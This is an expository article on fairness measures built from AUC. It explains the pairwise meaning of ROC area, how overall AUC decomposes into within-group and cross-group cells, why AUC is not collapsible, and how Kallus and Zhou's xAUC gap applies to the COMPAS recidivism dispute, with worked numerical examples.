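# Fairness measures based on AUC: comparing pairwise rankings within and across protected groups

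## What AUC measures, and how groups enter it

Fairness measures based on AUC test whether a numerical score ranks people from different social groups equally well. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a graph that originated in signal processing and is now used in medical statistics and machine learning to judge predictions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome the score predicts has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

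Analysts usually compute one AUC for a whole population. It combines pairs of people from the same group with pairs from different groups, such as those defined by sex, age or race. This AUC can be high even when the score ranks people from one group who have the outcome below people from another group who do not.

### Scores, cutoffs and the ROC curve

A risk score is a number that a model or a simple formula gives each person. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres and serves as a crude score for the risk of diabetes. More refined scores come from models fitted to past cases. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) describes their use in bail and sentencing, hospital triage, lending, and city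 maintenance and inspection. In many of these settings, it points out, people use the score for more than a yes-or-no decision. A lender also sets an interest rate, and a hospital also decides whom to see first, so the order in which the score ranks people has consequences too.

When the decision is yes or no, someone has to pick a cutoff score and act on everyone at or above it. People who have the outcome are positive cases, and people who do not are negative cases. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that score at or above the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that do.

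Choosing the cutoff is a judgement about harms. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a cutoff of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. When asked, clinicians in different countries gave cutoffs from 5% to 40%.

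The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every cutoff. When the cutoff is so high that nobody reaches it, both rates are 0. As it falls, more people reach it and both rates rise, until everyone does and both rates equal 1. The curve therefore runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. A useful score gives a curve that rises steeply before it moves right, because the positive cases reach the cutoff first.

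### AUC as a count of pairs

It takes a moment to see why the area under this curve should equal a probability about pairs of people. Suppose that no two people have the same score, and lower the cutoff past one person at a time. Each positive case moves the curve up one step. Each negative case moves it right one step, and so adds a thin vertical strip to the area underneath. The height of that strip is the share of positive cases already passed, which is the share of positive cases who score higher than this particular negative case. Add up the strips and the total is the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive case comes out on top. For continuous scores, *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) carries out the same argument with integrals. If $S_1$ is the score of a random positive case, $S_0$ that of a random negative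 case, and $f_0$ the density of the negative cases' scores, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int \mathrm{TPR}(t)\,f_0(t)\,dt=\Pr(S_1>S_0).$$

Real scores often come in a few whole-number grades, and then ties are common. The convention, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) restates, is to give a tied pair half credit:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(S_1>S_0)+\tfrac12\Pr(S_1=S_0).$$

The statistic behind AUC predates its use on models. In the 1940s Wilcoxon, and then Mann and Whitney, devised a test of whether the values in one sample tend to exceed those in another. The Mann–Whitney statistic U is the number of pairs, one value from each sample, in which the first sample's value is larger, with ties counted as half. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUC.

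Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists with a worked example. A single reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 patients without disease received 33, 6, 6, 11 and 2 ratings of 1 to 5, respectively, and the 51 with disease received 3, 2, 2, 11 and 33. That makes 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and the lower rating in 161. Counting each tie as half a win gives 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893. The trapezoidal area under the ROC curve from the same ratings is exactly equal.

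Some fairness papers, including Kallus and Zhou's, define AUC with a strict inequality, which gives ties no credit. This is harmless when scores are continuous, but on the CT ratings it would lower the AUC from 0.89 to 0.84.

### Why people use it

The AUC of the ADNEX model is the same whether clinicians use a cutoff of 5% or 40%. Van Calster and colleagues estimated it at 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93) on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They recommend reporting AUC in every such evaluation, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. Machine learning researchers have used AUC for decades. Bradley (1997), in *The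 Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, studied it as a way to evaluate learning algorithms.

The other attraction of AUC is that it does not depend on the base rate, the share of positive cases in a population, because it always compares one positive case with one negative case. Accuracy, the share of people a classifier gets right, depends heavily on the base rate. If 5% of people have a disease, a rule that declares everybody healthy is 95% accurate but detects no cases. Used as a score, the same rule ties every pair and gets an AUC of 0.5. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) uses this property to argue that analysts can safely compare AUCs, but not accuracies, between a dataset with a base rate of 0.3 and one with a base rate of 0.5.

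AUC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases, provided that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that this condition fails when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the warning overstated. In an epidemic, for example, more people catch the infection, but the infected still show the same symptoms in the same proportions, so the ROC curve does not change. They accepted the point about subclasses, however. In mobile-phone fraud, the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, each with their own habits. If the mix changes, the true and false positive rates may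 change too, even though no individual customer behaves differently. Social groups are subclasses of this kind, which is one way they can affect an AUC computed without regard to group.

### Groups and calibration

Protected groups are those that discrimination law singles out. In the United States, the protected categories include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age, disability and sexual orientation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that deleting the group from a model's inputs accomplishes little, since many other inputs correlate weakly with group membership and together often reveal it.

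Base rates frequently differ between groups. So can calibration, which is about whether a score means what it appears to mean as a probability. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of $r$, a share $r$ have the outcome. Group calibration requires the same within each group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a)=r \quad\text{for every score } r \text{ and every group } a,$$

where $Y=1$ marks a positive case, $R$ is the score and $A$ the group. Calibration and AUC measure different things. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below any sensible cutoff for advanced surgery, and the AUC would not move at all, because the order of the patients would be the same. Group calibration can also conflict with some of the fairness conditions that researchers build from pairs.

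The simplest of those conditions asks for equal within-group AUCs. An analyst computes AUC separately for each group, using only pairs in which both people belong to that group, and compares the results. A group's AUC equals one half plus the average of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, taken over cutoffs drawn at random from the group's own scores. AUC therefore gives more weight to cutoffs where more of the group's scores lie. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) applies this to a pretrial tool under which a court detains everyone with a score above 7. A different share of each group scores above 7, and the two groups' AUCs weight that cutoff differently. The paper proposes using the same weighting of cutoffs for both groups, most naturally the one set by the detention policy itself.

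Authors differ on which outcome they call positive, and this causes a lot of trouble in the literature. In their analysis of a criminal-justice dataset, Kallus and Zhou treat not reoffending as the positive outcome, whereas a lender predicting default will often call default positive. Reversing both the labels and the direction of the scores leaves the overall AUC unchanged, but a pair with a positive case from group A and a negative case from group B becomes a pair with a positive case from B and a negative case from A.

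### Eight people

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which extends these ideas to predictions of the time until an event, gives the example of an emergency room where two patients are waiting and predicted risk decides who is treated first. Suppose eight patients are waiting, four from group A and four from group B. The positive cases are the patients who will deteriorate without quick treatment, and patients with higher scores are treated earlier.

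| Group | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6 | 1, 3 |
| B | 7, 9 | 2, 5 |

Half of each group is positive, so nothing that follows comes from a difference in base rates. Four positive cases and four negative cases make 16 pairs:

| | A negative, 1 | A negative, 3 | B negative, 2 | B negative, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A positive, 4** | 4 > 1, correct | 4 > 3, correct | 4 > 2, correct | 4 < 5, **wrong** |
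| **A positive, 6** | 6 > 1, correct | 6 > 3, correct | 6 > 2, correct | 6 > 5, correct |
| **B positive, 7** | 7 > 1, correct | 7 > 3, correct | 7 > 2, correct | 7 > 5, correct |
| **B positive, 9** | 9 > 1, correct | 9 > 3, correct | 9 > 2, correct | 9 > 5, correct |

Fifteen of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, so the overall AUC is 15/16 = 0.9375. The area under the ROC curve is the same. As the cutoff falls, it first passes the positive cases at 9, 7 and 6, which raises the true positive rate to 0.75. It then passes the negative case at 5, which adds a strip 0.25 wide and 0.75 high. The positive case at 4 raises the rate to 1, so the strips for the remaining three negative cases have full height. The total area is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9375.

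Within group A, both positive cases (4 and 6) score higher than both negative cases (1 and 3), so the within-group AUC is 1. The AUC within group B is also 1, because the positive cases (7 and 9) score higher than the negative cases (2 and 5). An audit that compared only these two AUCs would find perfect ranking in both groups and no disparity between them. But the patient from A who scored 4 and will deteriorate waits behind the patient from B who scored 5 and will not, and no patient from B is in that position.

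A doctor who uses one cutoff for everybody cannot avoid this. If patients who score 5 or more are treated immediately, all of B's positive cases are treated, along with one of its negative cases, while one of A's two positive cases has to wait. Lowering the cutoff to 4 adds the patient from A, but B's negative case is still treated. A cutoff of 4 would separate A's positive and negative cases perfectly, and a cutoff of 6 would do the same for B, but no single cutoff works for all eight patients.

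Overall AUC doesn't show which groups the misranked pairs come from. If we swap two scores, so that the negative case from A has 5 and the negative case from B has 3, there is still one misranked pair and the AUC is still 0.9375. But both people in that pair now belong to A, so A's within-group AUC drops to 0.75 while B's stays at 1. *Towards Fair Predictions* distinguishes two failures: a model may rank people less accurately within one group than within another, or it may misrank pairs across groups more in one direction than in the other. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for adjusting scores, is also motivated by the fact that AUC doesn't account for group membership.

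The original eight patients also support Webb and Ting's concern about subclasses. Adding a copy of every positive case raises the base rate to two thirds but leaves the AUC at 0.9375, with 30 of 32 pairs correct. Adding copies of only B's positive cases raises the AUC to 0.958 (23 of 24 pairs), and adding copies of only A's lowers it to 0.917 (22 of 24). The patients' scores and the two within-group AUCs stay the same in every version. The overall AUC changes because it is a weighted average over the kinds of pair, and copying one group's positives changes how much weight falls on the pairs that contain the error.

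In the original table, four pairs are within A, four are within B, four compare a positive case from B with a negative case from A, and four compare a positive case from A with a negative case from B. The one error is among the last four pairs. AUC-based fairness measures differ in which of these pairs they count and how they average them.

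## How overall AUC splits into within-group and cross-group parts

The AUC over all 16 pairs from the eight patients is 0.9375. Computing the AUC separately for each of the four kinds of pair and averaging the results gives the same number, and this method works for any score and any number of groups.

To see why, draw one positive case and one negative case at random, independently of each other. The positive case comes from group $a$ with probability $\Pr(a\mid Y=1)$, which is the share of all positive cases who belong to $a$. The negative case comes from group $b$ with probability $\Pr(b\mid Y=0)$. Because the draws are independent, the chance of getting that combination of groups is the product of the two. Given the combination, the positive case has the higher score with some probability $\mathrm{AUC}(a,b)$, with ties counted as half. Adding up over every combination gives the overall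 AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\Pr(a\mid Y=1)\,\Pr(b\mid Y=0)\,\mathrm{AUC}(a,b).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are the same group, $\mathrm{AUC}(a,b)$ is that group's within-group AUC. When they differ, it is a cross-group AUC, which Kallus and Zhou named xAUC$(a,b)$ in the 2019 paper that contains this identity.

In a dataset, the weights come from counting pairs. If $P_a$ of the $P$ positive cases belong to $a$ and $N_b$ of the $N$ negative cases belong to $b$, then $P_aN_b$ of the $PN$ pairs are of type $(a,b)$, and the weight is $P_aN_b/PN$. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derive the identity this way for credit and fraud models in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They describe it as the first formal decomposition of its kind, though Kallus and Zhou had published it six years earlier.

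### The pair matrix

The AUCs fit naturally into a table, the pair matrix, with a row for the positive case's group and a column for the negative case's group. For $K$ groups it looks like this:

| Positive case from | Negative case from 1 | Negative case from 2 | … | Negative case from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | AUC(1,1) | AUC(1,2) | … | AUC(1,K) |
| **Group 2** | AUC(2,1) | AUC(2,2) | … | AUC(2,K) |
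| **…** | … | … | … | … |
| **Group K** | AUC(K,1) | AUC(K,2) | … | AUC(K,K) |

The within-group AUCs lie on the diagonal. There are only $K$ of them, against $K(K-1)$ cross-group AUCs, so four groups have 4 of the first kind and 12 of the second. For the eight patients the matrix is small:

| Positive case from | Negative case from A | Negative case from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 1 | 0.75 |
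| **Group B** | 1 | 1 |

Each group has two of the four positive cases and two of the four negative cases, so every cell has a weight of ½ × ½ = ¼. The overall AUC is (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.9375, as before.

The weights also explain why AUC changed when some patients in the example were duplicated. Doubling B's positive cases cuts A's share of the positive cases from a half to a third, so the weight of the imperfect cell falls from ¼ to ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. Doubling A's positive cases instead raises that weight from ¼ to ⅓.

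### Where the weights come from

Two things set the weights: how large each group is, and what its base rate is. Write $q_a$ for group $a$'s share of the population, $\pi_a$ for its base rate and $p$ for the base rate of the whole population. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of cell $(a,b)$, in the form used by Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (AUROC is another name for AUC):

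$$w_{ab}=\frac{q_a\pi_a}{p}\cdot\frac{q_b(1-\pi_b)}{1-p}.$$

If all the base rates are equal, this weight reduces to $q_aq_b$, so a small group's within-group AUC has little effect on the overall AUC. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a within-group weight of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If its within-group AUC fell from 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than chance, the overall AUC would drop by 0.001, too little to notice in an ordinary evaluation. The cells that compare the small group with everyone else have a combined weight of 0.095, so the same fall there would lower the overall AUC by 0.038.

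Unequal base rates tilt the weights in another way. Take two groups of the same size, with base rates of 60% in A and 20% in B. Group A then supplies three quarters of the positive cases and B supplies two thirds of the negative cases:

| Positive case from | Negative case from A | Negative case from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Group B** | 0.083 | 0.167 |

Comparisons of A's positive cases with B's negative cases carry half the weight in the overall AUC, while comparisons of B's positive cases with A's negative cases carry only a twelfth. This 6 to 1 ratio does not depend on the sizes of the groups, because $q_aq_b$ appears in both weights and cancels. If the AUC for the second set of comparisons fell from 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than chance, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.033. Training a model to maximise overall AUC therefore gives little reward for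 improving how it ranks B's positive cases against A's negative cases.

Sudjianto and Liu give a hypothetical credit model with an overall AUC of 0.90. Its AUC is 0.62 within young adults with short credit histories, 0.70 within seniors with irregular income, and 0.60 for seniors' positive cases against young adults' negative cases. These figures are possible only if the three cells together have at most a third of the weight, because each cell's AUC falls short of 1 by at least 0.30 while the overall AUC falls short by only 0.10.

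### Why within-group AUCs are not enough

Statisticians call a performance measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values for the groups. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), is collapsible because each person contributes one term and belongs to one group. Log loss, which also penalizes bad probabilities, is collapsible for the same reason. AUC is not, because its terms are pairs of people, and many pairs contain people from two different groups.

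Sudjianto and Liu illustrate this with six people in two clusters. In the first cluster, two positive cases have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and one negative case has 0.4. In the second, a positive case has 0.6 and two negative cases have 0.7 and 0.3. The clusters' Brier scores are 0.070 and 0.247, and their average, 0.158, equals the Brier score of all six people. The within-cluster AUCs are 1 and 0.5. Each within-cluster cell has a weight of 2/9, so their weighted average is 0.75, but the overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. The overall AUC is higher because it also includes the two cross-cluster cells, which together have 5/9 of the weight and in which every pair is in the right order.

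The overall AUC can be lower or higher than both within-group AUCs. It is lower for the eight patients, where both within-group AUCs are 1. To see how it can be higher, suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 80% and 20%, and a model gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. Scores tie within each group, so both within-group AUCs are 0.5. But 80% of the positive cases come from the first group and 80% of the negative cases come from the second, so 64% of positive-negative pairs combine a positive case from the first group with a negative case from the second. The model ranks all of these correctly. Another 32% of pairs are within a group and count as half because they tie, and the model ranks the remaining 4% incorrectly. The overall AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which many published models do not exceed, even though this model cannot distinguish between members of the same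 group.

Movahhedrad and colleagues credit recent work on the non-collapsibility of AUC to João Matos, Ben Van Calster and colleagues, whose *Collapsibility of Performance Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2026) examines the question for medical models and also divides AUC into within-group and cross-group parts. In a fairness audit, even a complete set of within-group AUCs does not determine the cross-group AUCs. In Kallus and Zhou's analysis of the COMPAS criminal-justice data, for instance, the two within-group AUCs differed by less than 0.04, while the two cross-group AUCs differed by 0.21.

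### When the mix of groups changes

The weights depend on who is in the population, so the same score can have a different AUC in two hospitals even if it works identically for each group in both. Movahhedrad and colleagues have an extreme example. Number the groups 1, 2, 3 and so on, assume a base rate of one half in each, and set the score to four times the group number, plus 1 for a positive case. Group 1 then has scores of 4 and 5, group 2 has 8 and 9, and group 3 has 12 and 13. (No real model could see the outcome like this, of course. The point is to have a score that is perfect inside every group.) The pair matrix for three groups is:

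| Positive case from | Negative case from 1 | Negative case from 2 | Negative case from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Group 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Group 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A positive case from group 1 ranks below every negative case from the other two groups. Since the base rates are equal, the weights are products of group shares, and the overall AUC is the sum of the squared shares plus the sum of $q_aq_b$ over the cells below the diagonal. All the weights add up to 1, and the cells below the diagonal have the same total weight as those above it, namely half of whatever the diagonal leaves over. So

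$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_a q_a^2+\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_a q_a^2\Big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_a q_a^2.$$

| Group shares | Sum of squared shares | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One group only | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Two groups of 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Four groups of 25% | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Twenty groups of 5% | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The score perfectly separates positive from negative cases within each group, but its overall AUC depends on the mix of groups. At a site where nine in ten patients belong to one group, the AUC would be 0.91, and evaluators would probably approve the score. At a site with twenty equally sized groups, the AUC would be barely better than guessing.

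The pair matrix and the base rates are enough to calculate the overall AUC for any other mix of groups, using the formula for the weights. This assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same among each group's positive cases and among its negative cases, which is the condition Webb and Ting worried about, applied within each group. If group A's patients at a new hospital are also sicker than those at the old one, the matrix changes and the calculation no longer holds.

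### How a score can win in every group and lose overall

Changing weights matter most when choosing between two scores. With a collapsible measure, a score that does better in every group also does better overall, because both scores are averaged over the same people with the same weights. With AUC, a score can do better in every group and still do worse overall.

Movahhedrad and colleagues compare the score above with a second one that ignores group. It gives every negative case 0 and gives a positive case 1 with probability $c$ and −1 otherwise, so its AUC is $c$ in every group and in every mixture of groups. With $c = 17/24$, or about 0.708, the first score has a higher AUC in each group, where its AUC is 1, and in any mixture of two groups, where its AUC is at least 0.75. With three equal groups, its AUC falls to 0.667, which is 1/24 below the second score's. The example extends to any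 number of groups $K$. For any $m$ smaller than $K$, there are two scores such that the first has a higher AUC in every mixture of up to $m$ groups and a lower AUC in the equal mixture of all $K$.

For two groups there is an exact test. When both base rates are one half it takes a simple form. Let one score be ahead of another by $d_A$ inside group A and by $d_B$ inside group B, and let $\bar d$ be its average lead in the two cross-group cells, which may be negative. It is at least as good in every mixture if $d_A$ and $d_B$ are not negative and

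$$\bar d\;\ge\;-\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}.$$

A score that leads by 0.04 in A and 0.01 in B can therefore have an average cross-group deficit of up to 0.02 without having a lower overall AUC in any mixture. With a deficit of 0.03, its overall AUC is lower in some mixtures. If a third of the population belongs to A, for example, it is lower by about 0.004. Leading within both groups thus doesn't guarantee a higher overall AUC. Larger leads in both groups allow a larger cross-group deficit, but if the lead in either group is zero, any cross-group deficit lowers the overall AUC in some mixtures.

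If one score has a higher AUC than another in every cell of the matrix, it also has a higher overall AUC in every mixture, because the weights are never negative. A score can be ahead in every mixture without being ahead in every cell, but checking for this gets hard as the number of groups grows. Movahhedrad and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-hard, so no fast method can solve every instance unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. This is a worst-case result, and with four groups they could search all the mixtures exactly.

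With more groups, they check a grid of mixtures where every share is a multiple of $1/m$. They then correct for the mixtures in between, because positive leads at every grid point don't guarantee positive leads between them. If the smallest lead on the grid is $\gamma_m$ and the largest lead inside any one group is $b$, the true smallest lead is at least $(m\gamma_m-b)/(m-1)$. With $m=40$, $\gamma_m=0.01$ and $b=0.2$, this bound is (0.4 − 0.2)/39, or about 0.005, so the score is ahead for every mixture.

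### Reversals in real scores

To find out whether reversals occur outside constructed examples, Movahhedrad and colleagues audited saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B, an open language model. The groups here are kinds of task rather than groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same. The 11,019 answers came from four question sets: 5,700 from MMLU (multiple choice on academic subjects), 2,000 from CoQA (conversations about a text), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 2,000 from TriviaQA (general knowledge). Each answer had 35 uncertainty scores, each from a different method of predicting whether the answer was wrong, so a wrong answer is the positive case. The 35 methods form 595 pairs to compare.

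The researchers split the answers into a discovery half and a confirmation half, and used the discovery half to pick the winner in each pair of methods, weighting the four tasks equally. In the confirmation half, 239 of these winners had the higher AUC in each of the four tasks separately. For 66 of the 239 (28%), the other method had the higher AUC in some mixture of the same four tasks.

Some of the reversals were large. Token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each word, beat a method based on Mahalanobis distance by at least 0.087 in every task and by 0.151 with the tasks in equal proportion, but trailed it by 0.123 in the mixture chosen for the test. Some reversals needed only a modest shift in the mix of tasks. For another pair of methods, starting from equal proportions, moving about 13% of the questions from some tasks to others was enough to put the winner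 behind by 0.01 in the discovery half, and about 17% was enough in the confirmation half.

However, the figure of 66 depends a good deal on what counts as a correct answer. The released labels for CoQA require the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly, so a right answer in different words is marked wrong. The researchers tried two other definitions of correctness on the 62 reversals found in the discovery half. Only 13 of these held up in the confirmation half under all three definitions. The token-entropy example did not, because under both alternatives that method was well ahead in the mixture where it had been behind. All the reversals in these data also appeared in mixtures of only two tasks, so the data contain no example of the more complex failures in which every two-group check passes, though they are possible in theory.

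Most of the reversals came from differences in scale. An uncertainty score may be higher on mathematics than on trivia whether or not the answers are wrong, much as B's scores were higher than A's in the emergency room. In a second analysis, added after seeing the first results, the researchers replaced each score with its rank within its task, so that every method had nearly the same distribution of scores in all four tasks. This left every within-task AUC unchanged, and none of the 239 comparisons still reversed.

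There is a mathematical reason for this. Once a score has the same distribution in every group, a positive case from A outranks a random member of B exactly as often as it outranks a random member of A, so the cross-group comparisons add nothing that the within-group ones do not already contain. Movahhedrad and colleagues show that the difference between two aligned scores' overall AUCs is then

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_a q_a\,\pi_a(1-\pi_a)\,\Delta_a}{p(1-p)},$$

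where $\Delta_a$ is the difference inside group $a$. Every multiplier is positive, so a score that wins in each group must win overall. If the second score is a constant, with an AUC of one half everywhere, the formula gives the first score's overall AUC from its within-group AUCs, the group shares and the base rates, with no need for the rest of the matrix. Ranking the eight patients within their groups, for example, gives an overall AUC of 1.

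After alignment, the order of 347 of the 595 pairs of methods still depended on the mixture, down from 422, because many methods are better at one task and worse at another. Alignment also discards any information that group membership gives about risk, which can lower the overall AUC. For example, the lazy model's AUC would drop from 0.80 to 0.5.

Reversals were rarer in a second audit, which compared four confidence scores for detecting the mistakes of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs spoiled by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, one score won in all four of these families of damage, and it stayed ahead in every possible mixture of them. When the researchers split the families into 15 specific types of damage, the same score won in every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of those winners stayed ahead in every mixture of the types,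 one fell behind by at least 0.05 in some mixture, and the grid was too coarse to decide the other three.

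## The cross-group AUC gap (xAUC)

Among the eight emergency patients, the only misranked pair was a positive case from A ranked behind a negative case from B. Kallus and Zhou's measure for this kind of error compares the two cross-group cells of the pair matrix for two given groups. Much of the later work on AUC and fairness starts from this measure.

They begin with a curve. An ordinary ROC curve takes the true positive rate and the false positive rate from the same people. The cross-ROC curve, or xROC, takes the true positive rate from group $a$ and the false positive rate from group $b$. At a cutoff $\theta$, with the horizontal coordinate first, its point is

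$$\mathrm{xROC}_{a,b}(\theta)=\big(\mathrm{FPR}_b(\theta),\ \mathrm{TPR}_a(\theta)\big).$$

The area under this curve is xAUC$(a,b)$, by the same argument about strips that applies to the ordinary ROC curve.

Among the eight patients, A's positive cases score 4 and 6, and B's negative cases score 2 and 5. Lowering the cutoff past 6 raises A's true positive rate to 0.5. Lowering it past B's negative case at 5 then adds a strip 0.5 wide and 0.5 high to the area under the curve. Lowering it past 4 raises the true positive rate to 1, and lowering it past 2 adds a strip 0.5 wide and 1 high, so the area is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. On the reverse curve, both of B's positive cases (9 and 7) score higher than both of A's negative cases (3 and 1), so the area is 1.

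The xAUC gap is the difference between the two areas:

$$\Delta\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b)=\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b)-\mathrm{xAUC}(b,a).$$

Here the gap is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Whether a negative gap is bad for A depends on what a high score leads to. In the emergency room it leads to earlier treatment, so the gap is bad for A. If a high score led to jail, A's positive cases would benefit from the same error. Kallus and Zhou generally label the outcome associated with a benefit as positive, so a negative gap disadvantages $a$. Reversing both the labels and the scores swaps the two cells, which changes the sign of the gap but not its size. *FairPOT* uses the absolute difference, which avoids the sign problem but doesn't show which group is worse off.

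Each point on a cross-ROC curve applies one cutoff to both groups. Kallus and Zhou think this is realistic, because laws against disparate treatment tend to rule out a separate cutoff for each group. But the two areas weight the cutoffs differently, because xAUC(A,B) averages over the scores of B's negative cases and xAUC(B,A) over those of A's. *One Curve, Different Weights* found much the same problem in comparisons of within-group AUCs.

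The gap can be zero even when the ranking is poor. Both xAUCs are 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a completely random one, so the gap is zero in either case. An audit therefore needs both xAUCs as well as the gap.

### Normally distributed scores

If the scores are normally distributed within each combination of group and outcome, xAUC has a simple formula. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with the difference of the means as its mean and the sum of the variances as its variance. Let $d$ be the mean score of $a$'s positive cases minus that of $b$'s negative cases, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the variances of those two sets of scores. Then

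$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b)=\Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

An xAUC gap can come from the means or the variances of the scores. For example, the means cause a gap if every variance is 1, group A's negative and positive cases have means of 0 and 1.5, and group B's means are both 0.5 higher. The variances cause a gap if both groups have means of 0 and 1.5, but the variance is 0.5 for A's positive cases and B's negative cases, and 1.5 for A's negative cases and B's positive cases.

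| Scores | AUC within A | AUC within B | xAUC(A,B) | xAUC(B,A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's scores 0.5 higher | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.760 | 0.921 | −0.161 |
| Same means, different variances | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.933 | 0.807 | +0.126 |

The within-group AUCs are equal in both versions. When all the variances are equal, the sign of the gap depends only on which group has the larger sum of its two means. In the other version, the means don't differ between the groups. A's positive cases and B's negative cases cluster tightly around their means and rarely overlap, while A's negative cases and B's positive cases are spread out and overlap more. Comparing the groups' average scores would not reveal the resulting gap.

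A shift in scores between groups can greatly lower one of the cross-group AUCs. If B's scores were shifted up by 1.5 instead of 0.5, A's positive cases would have the same distribution as B's negative cases. xAUC(A,B) would then be 0.5, while both within-group AUCs would still be 0.856.

### The COMPAS dispute

Kallus and Zhou's main example comes from a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

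For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to court records. It counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. It had two full years of information for 7,214 people. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

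Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and is now called equivant, analysed ProPublica's data and rejected its conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* summarises the defence as "accuracy equity", meaning that the within-group AUCs were about the same for Black and White defendants, and "predictive parity", meaning that a rating implied about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica's own tables support predictive parity reasonably well, since 63% of the Black defendants rated medium or high reoffended, against 59% of the White defendants. ProPublica replied that the results look different from the perspective of defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly marked as future criminals. ProPublica's tables also show that COMPAS rated 59% of all Black defendants medium or high, against 35% of White defendants.

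The pair matrix contains both sides' evidence. Treat the rating as a score with two values, low risk being the better one, and let the positive cases be the people who did not reoffend, as Kallus and Zhou do. If a share $p$ of the positive cases and a share $q$ of the negative cases have the low-risk rating, then counting ties as half gives an AUC of $(1+p-q)/2$. ProPublica's counts give these four values:

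| Did not reoffend | Reoffended: Black | Reoffended: White |
|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 0.636 | 0.537 |
| **White** | 0.743 | 0.644 |

The two within-group AUCs, 0.636 and 0.644, are almost equal, as Northpointe argued, but the cross-group values are far apart. The AUC is 0.537, only slightly better than guessing, for White defendants who reoffended against Black defendants who did not, and 0.743 for Black defendants who reoffended against White defendants who did not. The xAUC gap is 0.537 − 0.743 = −0.206. Up to sign, this is the average of the two differences that ProPublica reported: 21.4 percentage points between the false positive rates and 19.7 points between the false negative rates. The same relation holds for any rating with a single cutoff.

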